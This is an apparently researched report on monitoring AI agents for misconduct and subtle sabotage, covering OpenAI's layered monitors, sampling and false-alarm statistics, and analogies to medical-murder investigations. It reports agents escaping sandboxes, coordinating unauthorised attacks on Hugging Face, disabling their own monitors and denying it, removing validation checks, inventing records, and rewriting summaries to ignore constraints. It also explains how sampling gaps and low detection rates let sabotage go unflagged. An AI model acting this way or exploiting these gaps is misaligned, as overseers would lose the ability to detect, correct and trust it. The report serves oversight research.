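Investigators had to combine the records of many agents to establish that scale. The combined records also let them trace how agents influenced each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part. The first agent's transcript contains the "GO" message, but investigators also need the second agent's transcript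 to find out who wrote it and why.

Reviewing the agents together also suggested that apparently impossible tasks were a cause of the misconduct. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. An investigator who read a single transcript would see an agent struggling with a hard problem, but not that the misconduct clustered around such tasks.

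OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It found that as training went on, the model had probed its surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often, and serious unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. This is the most useful finding for cumulative sabotage, because a monitor that tracked both rates across episodes might have flagged the problem before any single transcript looked alarming. However, OpenAI measured the increases after the incident, with monitors it had improved specifically to detect these behaviours.

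The agents were trying to get a higher score and wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Investigators would have no message board to read if an agent only made slightly too many errors, because it would not need to coordinate with other agents.

### Four layers of review

On 29 October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out a larger system in four layers. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe how they work:

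1. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text, look for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history and run code to test a suspicion. One version looks for incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour worth studying.
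4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Comparing transcripts with network logs is valuable because the logs don't depend on the agent's own account. If an agent writes that it worked offline, a log of its connections can show that it didn't. But a log would not help reveal a subtle mistake in a data analysis, where the program ran exactly as the transcript shows.

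The probes in the first layer could miss kinds of misconduct they weren't trained to recognise. OpenAI therefore sends a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag to the reviewing model in the second layer. If that model finds three real cases in the sample, there were probably about 60 in all the unflagged traffic. Finding none would not rule out missed cases, because even if there were 58, the sample would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The estimate also covers only misconduct that the reviewing model can recognise, so it would not include a deliberate bug that looks innocent to both layers. Internal coding work and the training of OpenAI's most advanced models go straight to the reviewing model.

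The system covers every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It also covers all internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. A separate version monitors some use by outside customers. That version can pause a conversation but doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff.

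OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors based on two other models in the same family. Part of that advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol. OpenAI gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how strongly a lack of alerts suggests that there was nothing to detect.

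OpenAI has also tried to avoid teaching its models to hide misconduct. If training penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a forbidden plan, the model might learn to keep the plan out of its reasoning, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example. Even so, it says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. The same monitor that relied on written reasoning in March may therefore detect less in a later model.

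### What the replay can show

OpenAI ran the new monitors on the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI says such an alert would have given staff time to intervene well before the agents reached outside services.

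The result is good evidence that the new system would catch a close repeat of the incident, but weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it strengthened its monitors. The company ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation.

Even a replay that OpenAI had not prepared for would be a single case. A system that catches one incident out of one might detect only 5% of such incidents, since a system with that detection rate would still succeed one time in 20. If it caught 20 independent incidents out of 20, its detection rate would, by the same reasoning, be at least 86%, but only for incidents like those in the test.

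A large incident also gives a monitor many chances to flag something. If 700 agents take part and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, it will flag at least one 99.9% of the time. The alert in the replay came early, when fewer agents had joined, so the monitor had fewer chances. Still, a prompt alert about a group doesn't imply a high detection rate for a single trajectory.

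A replay can't show how people would respond, either. No one responded in time to the signs that staff noticed in May. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must act on an alert and who can stop a run.

A live case from September is more convincing. During training, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Nobody had given the monitors this case in advance, but it was another sandbox escape, which OpenAI had been working to detect since July.

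### Looking for failures that nobody listed

A monitor told to look for escapes may miss other kinds of harm. In January 2026, OpenAI described a way to search for failures without listing them first (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). Language models read past ChatGPT conversations and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped similar problems together.

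Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one, a user asked for a small program to delete selected data and found that it had deleted entire rows. In another, ChatGPT asked nearly the same unnecessary question in eight consecutive messages, which together annoyed the user although no single question was a problem. More capable models were better judges in a separate test, which OpenAI had designed to contain more problem cases than normal traffic.

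A worsening mood doubles the odds that a conversation contains a violation, which helps reviewers choose what to read but doesn't establish what happened. If 1% of ordinary conversations contain a violation, about 2% of those with a worsening mood do, and the other 98% are false leads. The method also requires users to react during the conversation, and someone whose experiment is spoiled by a plausible coding error may not find out for months, if ever. A company could adapt the idea to research agents by looking for later signs, such as code that colleagues had to rewrite or results that failed to replicate. Those signs would take longer to appear, and honest errors would produce them too.

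OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two other ways to look beyond known incidents. In one, different models continue the same set of real conversations from the same point, while another model simulates any tool responses. Giving every model the same work removes much of the difference in difficulty that makes ordinary records hard to compare. But a model may notice that the tool responses are artificial and change its behaviour.

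In the other approach, auditing agents repeatedly alter tasks and environments to find conditions in which a model misbehaves. They found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress and models that invented replacement records without telling the user. Both behaviors resemble spoiled research more than a sandbox escape does, because the user receives work that looks finished. Because these audits search for misbehavior, they don't measure how often it occurs in normal work. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misconduct and that people may have to watch for a long time to see a rare failure.

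OpenAI's published incidents have the same limitation. In September 2026, it started a regular system for reporting misconduct and released six cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that one model had altered the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such instances. Altered summaries are a serious concern for monitoring across sessions because a later session may rely on them as an honest record. OpenAI warned that the cases do not show how often misconduct occurs, and calculating a rate from the 27 instances would require the number of summaries checked.

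### What sampling does to the evidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes offline monitors, which read records after the agent has acted. Their coverage varies by type of traffic, and the company samples as little as 0.2% of some types. For detecting cumulative sabotage, the sampling matters more than the delay, and it affects the detection of rare acts and raised error rates differently.

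Suppose a company reads a random share of trajectories. The table shows how many sabotaged trajectories there would have to be for a 95% chance of reading at least one. It also shows how much work the 6% agent would do before the company had checked the 6,600 tasks the fixed test needs.

| Share read | Sabotaged trajectories needed to read one (95% chance) | Tasks done before the test is complete | Deliberate errors by then |
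|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 6,600 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 132,000 | 1,320 |
| 0.2% | about 1,500 | 3.3 million | 33,000 |

If a monitor reads 0.2% of trajectories, it will miss an agent's single serious act 998 times in 1,000. If the agent commits ten such acts, there is still a 98% chance that the monitor reads none of them. These figures assume that the monitor recognises every act it reads. If it detected 78%, the best result for sandbagging in METR's MALT tests, about 1,900 sabotaged trajectories would be needed instead of 1,500.

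A raised error rate is much easier to detect by sampling, because it shows up in any random sample. A company that read 0.2% of the 20 million tasks its agents do each month would read 40,000. If it could grade them all correctly, it would have enough data to detect the 6% agent after about five days. Sampling would delay detection, and the agents would have made 33,000 deliberate errors by then.

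Real monitors usually produce suspicion scores instead of correct grades. The weak monitor in the earlier example, which was barely better than chance on single trajectories, needed about 58,000 scored episodes. If only 0.2% of episodes were sampled, the agents would have to complete 29 million episodes to produce that many.

Random sampling also separates related sessions. In the earlier example, an agent wrote a false note about sensors on Monday and a later session relied on it on Thursday. If a company samples each session separately at 0.2%, the chance that it reads both is 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million. If it samples whole projects at the same rate, the chance is two in a thousand, 500 times higher. However, sampling whole projects gives a less precise estimate of the overall error rate, because tasks within a project are correlated.

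A low sampling rate is easier to defend for routine work than for safety research. If an agent makes all its deliberate errors in safety research, a separate test of that work needs only about 100 checked tasks. Monitors who read every safety task would reach that number quickly, but at a 0.2% sampling rate the agent would complete 50,000 safety tasks first. A company-wide average can therefore hide the most important coverage figure, the one for safety research.

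### What outside reviewers found

Companies' claims about coverage are hard to verify from outside. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The review also provides evidence about Google's internal agents, whereas Google DeepMind's experiments with DISCO, described earlier, did not measure misconduct in company traffic.

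METR and Redwood Research later reviewed OpenAI's monitoring. Each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August, with access to its code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion that OpenAI described in October.

The reviewers found gaps in coverage and ways an agent could, in principle, have hidden some of its actions from monitoring. They estimated that the system was set up to review only about 75% to 94% of the work that OpenAI's internal agents did with GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. In March, OpenAI's researcher had put coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9%. The figures cover different periods and traffic, so they don't strictly conflict, but they show why an outside check is worthwhile.

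The gaps in a real system's monitoring depend on how and where an agent runs, so the unread trajectories are not a random sample. If 25% of trajectories went unread at random, a monitor that detects 80% of the sabotage in what it reads would still catch 60% overall. But if all of one agent's work falls into a gap, the monitor catches none of its sabotage, however long the agent operates, and reading more of the covered traffic won't help.

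The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the review's full 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers had not verified the repairs. METR first repeated OpenAI's statement that it had fixed every weakness, then corrected this on 29 October because one repair was still in progress.

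### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents interfered with monitoring during ordinary coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an agent turned off alerts meant for the security team on 3 October. Someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it apparently applied the instruction to the alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents starting software with monitoring turned off.

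OpenAI says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior" and is still trying to determine whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or have a tendency to avoid monitoring. The first case has a plausible innocent explanation. The false denial in the second is more troubling, but a model can give a wrong account of its work without intending to deceive.

A period without alerts may mean that nothing happened or that the monitor was not running. A company can tell these apart by keeping a separate list of all agent runs and comparing it with the list of trajectories its monitors have read. Any run missing from the monitors' list would need an explanation. The check would work best if it ran on systems the agents can't change.

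In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented monitoring as one of several protections, along with alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. Sandboxes and blocking can limit a break-in even when a monitor misses it, but they do much less against an agent that does permitted work slightly badly.

### What a lack of alerts means

These systems have mostly caught conspicuous conduct, such as escaping from a sandbox, using someone else's credentials or sending forbidden messages. Many of those acts broke a clear rule, and agents often described them openly. The absence of alerts about quiet sabotage is reassuring only to the extent that a monitor would be likely to flag it.

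OpenAI's record from March shows no alerts at the highest severity. If each sabotaged trajectory has the same independent chance of triggering an alert, we can calculate how many there could be with a 5% chance that none triggers one.

| Detection rate | Sabotaged trajectories that could all go unflagged |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

This calculation doesn't include the total number of trajectories. Reading tens of millions of trajectories instead of thousands makes the monitor more likely to see any sabotage that occurs, but no better at recognising it.

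If OpenAI's agents completed 20 million tasks and all behaved like the 6% agent, they would have made 200,000 deliberate errors. A monitor that recognised even 1% of these would have raised 2,000 alerts, twice the number of moderate alerts OpenAI reported from all causes. OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence against sabotage on that scale if the detection rate was at least 1%, but would be compatible with it if the rate was much lower.

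Results from controlled tests can't settle which is true. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts are 0.005% of 20 million trajectories, whereas METR tested its monitors at a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs. If the scores for honest runs and for sabotage followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor that detected 78% of sabotage at METR's threshold would detect only about 7% at a threshold that flagged 0.005% of honest runs. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's alerts depend on severity as well as suspicion. This probably makes cumulative sabotage even harder to detect, since a small coding error would be rated as minor even if the monitor labeled it as possibly deliberate.

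A company could measure how often it catches subtle sabotage by planting errors that could pass as honest mistakes in copies of real internal trajectories, alongside ordinary errors of the same kinds, and running the copies through its normal monitoring. OpenAI already tests its system with simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Outsiders would learn far more from published detection rates for subtle errors, measured at the thresholds that trigger alerts in normal use, than from another count of trajectories read.

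## False alarms, review work and cost

A company has to choose an alert threshold before it can measure how much subtle sabotage its monitor catches, and that choice depends largely on how many false alarms its staff can review. Sabotage is presumably rare, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

### Ten thousand alerts for ninety cases

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories a month, and 100 of them contain sabotage. A monitor that detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alerts would be true. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each alert, reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours a month, or full-time work for about 16 people.

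Fifteen minutes per alert may be optimistic. The people who read transcripts for SHADE-Arena spent 103 minutes on each and still judged them poorly. At that pace, reviewing the same alerts would take about 17,300 hours.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for intruders. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are true:

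P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)],

where I is an intrusion and A an alarm. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 makes only about 2% of the alarms true. At 1 in 100,000, two thirds are true. Detection matters much less, because lowering it from 100% to 70% at that second rate only reduces the share of true alarms from 67% to 58%.

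Axelsson also believed that staff who mostly saw false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even if they had time to check each one. That was a judgement rather than an experimental result, and the frequency of intrusions was an assumption, but the arithmetic applies to any rare event. For half of its alerts to be true, the company with a million trajectories can have only 90 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 9 in 100,000.

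| False-positive rate | Alerts a month | Share that are true | Review at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,085 | 0.2% | 12,500 hours |
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 2,500 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 270 hours |
| 0.009% | 180 | 50% | 45 hours |

The table assumes that detection stays at 90%, which would require a better monitor in each row. If the scores of honest and sabotaged trajectories follow bell curves of equal width, raising the same monitor's threshold until half its alerts are true lowers its detection rate to 36%. The monitor then produces 36 true alerts and 36 false ones, and misses 64 sabotaged trajectories.

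Confirming a false-positive rate this low is also hard. A company would need about 33,000 honest trajectories with no false flags to be 95% confident that the rate was below 9 in 100,000. METR's MALT dataset, one of the larger public collections, has about a thirtieth as many confirmed honest runs.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognised 80% of the true cases and wrongly confirmed 2% of the false alarms, then from the original 10,089 alerts they would catch 72 cases of sabotage and mistake 200 honest trajectories for sabotage. Nearly three quarters of their accusations would be wrong.

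### The cost of reading and screening

If each trajectory has 200,000 tokens and a capable monitor costs $2 per million tokens (an illustrative price), reading one trajectory costs 40 cents and reading a million a month costs $400,000. A cheaper model can screen them first. If it sends 6% to the capable monitor, that monitor's monthly bill falls to $24,000. Screening at 10 cents per million tokens adds $20,000, for a total of $44,000.

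The screen also limits detection, because the capable monitor never receives the trajectories the screen drops. If the screen passes on 85 of the 100 sabotaged trajectories and the monitor detects 90% of those, the system catches about 77. The screen is most likely to drop trajectories with deniable errors, because these errors look ordinary. A screen that could not detect such errors would pass on about six in 100 of these trajectories, the same as random selection.

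A company can estimate this loss by sending a random sample of the dropped trajectories to the capable monitor, as OpenAI does in its layered system. Reading 5% of the 940,000 dropped trajectories would cost another $18,800, nearly doubling the capable monitor's bill, and would still leave most of the dropped sabotage unread.

Screening may also reduce the number of false alerts. If the capable monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 60,000 trajectories it read, there would be about 600 false alerts instead of 9,999. The real number would probably be higher, because the screen sends it unusual trajectories, and monitors tend to flag unusual honest work by mistake.

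Some improvements that worked in experiments multiply the cost of reading trajectories. Averaging five judgements, which helped one of the monitors that Ben-Levi and colleagues tested, would raise the full bill from $400,000 to $2 million. Rereading a 200,000-token trajectory from the start after every 20,000 tokens means processing 1.1 million tokens in total, though reusing stored computation would reduce the extra processing.

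Public figures for what companies spend on monitoring are scarce, but its cost can be compared with that of running the agents. An agent that takes 100 steps while its context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens processes about 10 million tokens, because it rereads its context at every step. A monitor that reads the trajectory once adds 2% to that. The difference in price is smaller because agents reuse stored computation, but reading everything once would probably still add only modestly to the bill. Human review could easily cost more than the screened system. At $100 an hour, 2,500 hours of review a month would cost $250,000.

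### Pooling the flags

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when intrusions are rare, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond. Another option is to count flags over a group of trajectories and respond only when a group has too many.

Suppose the million trajectories come from 1,000 projects of equal size. An honest project receives 10 false flags a month on average. If the company investigates only projects with at least 25 flags, and false flags are independent, it will have a false alarm about once every two years across all projects. A project that contained all 100 sabotaged trajectories would receive about 99 flags, so the company would almost certainly investigate it. Even a project with only 20 sabotaged trajectories would be investigated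 about 83% of the time.

This works because the sabotage is concentrated in one of the groups the company happens to compare. If the 100 sabotaged trajectories were spread evenly across all projects, no project would stand out. The company-wide total would rise from about 10,000 flags to about 10,089, which is within normal variation.

Pooling can also raise an alarm without showing which trajectories contain sabotage. When 90 of a project's 99 flags are true, a reviewer can start with the flagged trajectories and expect to find sabotage. But when an agent makes 600 errors where an honest agent would make 500, the alarm applies only to the whole set. Adding more tasks would make the excess more certain without making any particular error more suspicious.

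*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes a similar problem in the 1988 criminal trial of Jane Bolding, a nurse in the United States. Bolding had been the primary nurse on duty during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had been on duty for more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist put the probability of this happening by chance at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the statistics placed her at the scene but did not connect her with a criminal act.

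### Harold Shipman's patients

Medicine provides field evidence on whether statistics can detect repeated harm when each act looks natural. Harold Shipman was an English family doctor, or GP, who murdered patients by injection, often in their own homes. Most were older women whose deaths seemed unremarkable. Police arrested him in 1998. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones.

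A later review compared the number of death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected based on other local doctors. For patients aged 65 or over, it estimated 175 excess deaths among women and 49 among men, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group that the inquiry later confirmed. The estimate did not show which patients he had murdered, so investigators had to examine individual deaths.

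Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's sequential test to Shipman's records and found that it would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. In his *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024), Spiegelhalter said that the 1985 alarm would have come after about 40 deaths and might have saved more than 200 later victims. The 1997 alarm would have come only a year before Shipman's arrest.

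In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) ran a more realistic test than one in which the researchers already knew which doctor to examine. They used CUSUM charts to monitor annual deaths from 1993 to 1999 in five English health authorities. Of the 1,009 doctors, 12 crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best report that the other 11 had a substantial share of patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

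Spiegelhalter discussed these results again in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital. He said that the other 11 doctors had all triggered the alarm before Shipman did. A confidential investigation found that these doctors were working with hospices and retirement communities. In a separate statement to the inquiry, the neonatologist Edile Murdoch said that monitoring these data would have drawn attention to Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, but that the signal alone would not have shown he was a murderer.

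One true alarm out of 12 is a good result for such a rare crime, but it is partly due to the study's choice of doctors, which included Shipman. If innocent doctors crossed the threshold at the same rate among the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales, there would be about 300 false alarms over the seven years, or about 40 a year. Checking 40 doctors a year confidentially seems manageable, but publicly accusing that many would not be.

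Spiegelhalter also described a national system he helped design, which monitored at least 10,000 hospital mortality indicators at once. Statisticians often treat a result in the top 2.5% as worth an alert, but across 10,000 indicators that would produce about 250 alerts by chance at every check. The system therefore flagged only extreme results. As soon as it began operating, it flagged Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust whose failures later led to a public inquiry.

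A company that monitors many agents on many kinds of task would have to set similarly strict limits. Shipman's case is encouraging only for detecting large effects, since his patients were dying at about double the rate statisticians expected by the time the 1985 alarm would have sounded. The 6% agent's error rate is only 1.2 times an honest agent's.

### Case mix and overdispersion

The doctors who worked with hospices show the effect of case mix, the mixture of patients that each doctor treats. Aylin and colleagues adjusted for age, but the death rates of individual GPs still varied more than 30-fold. *Could maths have caught Shipman* quotes the researchers on why methods developed for factories don't transfer directly to medicine. A factory process that is working normally usually varies only at random, while health outcomes also vary for reasons such as changes in case mix.

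The project alarm described above can produce far too many false alarms if flag counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than chance alone would predict. That example assumed a 1% false-positive rate in every honest project. Suppose the rate still averages 1% but lies between about 0.3% and 2.2% in most honest projects, because some involve unusual commands or difficult code. About 23 honest projects would then reach 25 flags every month, compared with one every two years under the original assumption.

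Raising the limit to about 50 flags would make false alarms as rare as before. A project with 100 sabotaged trajectories would still exceed the limit, but one with 20 would average only 28 flags and usually go undetected.

More data does not solve the problem. Suppose every agent in the company were a copy of the 6% agent, so that 10,000 of the month's million trajectories contained a deliberate error. If the monitor detected only 10% of those, monthly flags would rise from about 10,000 to 10,900. If chance were the only source of variation, that would be nine standard deviations above normal. But if the false-positive rate also varied by about 10% from month to month as the work changed, the extra 900 flags would be within the normal range.

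Aylin and colleagues estimated how much doctors varied for unmeasured reasons and widened the alarm limits accordingly. The same approach would prevent many false alarms about agents. However, if many projects contained some sabotage, it would count part of the resulting variation as innocent and widen the limits to allow for it. Recording more about each task is better because the monitor can then compare similar tasks. A flag rate of 2% may be alarming for routine data entry but normal for security testing.

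### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

After an appeal in 2004, Lucia de Berk, a Dutch paediatric nurse, stood convicted of murdering seven patients and attempting to murder three. A criminologist had testified that the probability of so many deaths and resuscitations occurring on her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million. The prosecution also relied on weak toxicological evidence and on diary entries about a secret "compulsion". A court acquitted her in 2010, after statisticians and medical experts challenged the evidence.

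The first error was in how investigators collected the data. Gill (2026), in *There to care; not to kill*, says that they left out events that had been considered unsuspicious because de Berk was absent. Medical experts also told the court that they would normally have thought certain incidents were natural, but decided otherwise because she was there. Her presence therefore helped produce the statistic that the prosecution used against her. Gill is a statistician who played a major part in the campaign to clear de Berk, and his paper is an unreviewed preprint. However, Green and colleagues also list biased data collection among the problems.

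The criminologist then multiplied three p-values, one for each workplace. This exaggerates the evidence because even an unremarkable p-value is less than 1. A nurse with a p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 workplaces would have a product of about one in a million. A company that tests its agents separately on many projects could make the same mistake. The company can multiply e-values from independent projects, but it needs a different method to combine p-values.

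The analysis also ignored other explanations for the deaths. Green and colleagues report that the hospital had assessed de Berk as an excellent nurse and given her harder tasks. At about the same time, managers decided to move babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to medium care, and deaths on her ward rose. Green and colleagues say the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25 with the errors corrected, while Gill puts it at 1 in 50.

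Even a correctly calculated p-value is not the probability that the accused is innocent. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a particular medical professional is a serial killer at about one in millions. Suppose the odds are one in five million, and a cluster of deaths is a million times more probable if the nurse is a killer than if it arose by chance. The odds of guilt are then one to five, a probability of about 17%. Axelsson described the same base-rate problem, but here a false alarm has much worse consequences.

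Searching for clusters makes finding a coincidence even more likely. Green and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a 93% chance that at least one day will have eight or more, although the chance for any particular day is below 1%. Someone who notices a cluster and then calculates its probability will overstate the evidence.

To reduce bias, they recommend that independent panels guide investigations and that specialists receive only the information they need. In an experiment they cite, forensic pathologists were more likely to call a child's death a homicide when told the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than when told the child was white and in a grandmother's care. Reviewers who know that an agent is under suspicion might likewise see intent in ordinary bugs. A company could give them an unlabelled mix of 100 errors from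 that agent and 100 from a trusted baseline. If they judged 30 of the agent's errors to be deliberate and only 10 of the baseline's, the difference would be meaningful even though some individual judgements were wrong.

### Acting on an aggregate alarm

Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using statistical monitoring as a screening tool, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. Investigators need to check the data before they look for a culprit. When Spiegelhalter led the statisticians at an inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol, there were seven datasets on mortality and no two agreed. For AI agents, a change in the grading software or in the kinds of task assigned could produce a false excess of errors.

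The date when a rate changed can suggest a cause. Green and colleagues describe a neonatal ward in England where deaths appeared to increase and suspicion fell on the staff. A statistician worked out when the rate had risen, and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula. A company could compare the date when an excess of errors began with its records of new models, prompts and tools. Sabotage becomes less likely if the errors began when the company installed a new data library, and more likely if they began with a new model and appear only in safety research.

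After an alarm, the company can replay some of the tasks with another model or a different apparent purpose, a check that isn't available to a hospital investigating patient deaths. The company should also check the alarm against new episodes, because the ones that triggered it are likely to exaggerate the excess.

The other major difference is that many agents may be copies of one model. If one nurse is a murderer, that is little reason to suspect the nurse on the next shift, but a company can combine evidence from thousands of copies because they share the same weights.

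Shared weights also change the base-rate calculation. An average of 100 sabotaged trajectories a month could mean about 100 every month, or a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance that the model is a saboteur responsible for 10,000. In the second case, alerts about the model are either all false or include many true ones, so reviewers shouldn't judge each alert independently. A few confirmed cases would be a reason to reopen dismissed alerts.

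A company can act on weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. A 17% chance of guilt is far too low to imprison a nurse, but it could easily justify moving safety research to another model for a few weeks. The company can also check more of the agent's work and correct every error it finds, without deciding which were deliberate. Correcting all 600 errors to remove 100 deliberate ones does not waste effort, because the other 500 are errors too. Evidence of intent matters more for decisions such as whether to retrain the model or stop using it altogether.

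### The privacy cost of long records

All of these steps require records. A million 200,000-token trajectories a month amount to roughly 10 terabytes of text a year, which is cheap to store. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage cost, because trajectories can contain employees' messages, customers' data, passwords and unpublished research. Grouping them by project or user also creates a detailed history of what people asked the agents to do.

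At a 1% false-positive rate, false alarms would have reviewers reading 9,999 honest trajectories every month, along with any private information in them. Pooling the flags can greatly reduce how much they read, but it requires the company to link trajectories and keep them for longer.

Counts reveal much less than full transcripts. The test for the 6% agent needs only each task's outcome and details such as its date, type and model version. A company could keep these records for years and delete the transcripts after 90 days. Similarly, Aylin and colleagues used counts of patients and deaths in the Shipman study instead of medical notes. But their data included little about the patients' health, which is one reason doctors with many frail patients looked suspicious. Collecting less information protects patients' privacy but can lead to more innocent people being investigated.

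Deleting transcripts early also makes an aggregate alarm harder to investigate. If a safety research team completes 500 checked tasks a month, the fixed test for the 6% agent takes about 13 months. With a 90-day limit, the company would delete most of the relevant text before the alarm, and reviewers could not make unlabeled comparisons of the errors or reread the old work with a better monitor. A company could keep complete records for safety research alone, restrict who may open them, and log every access.
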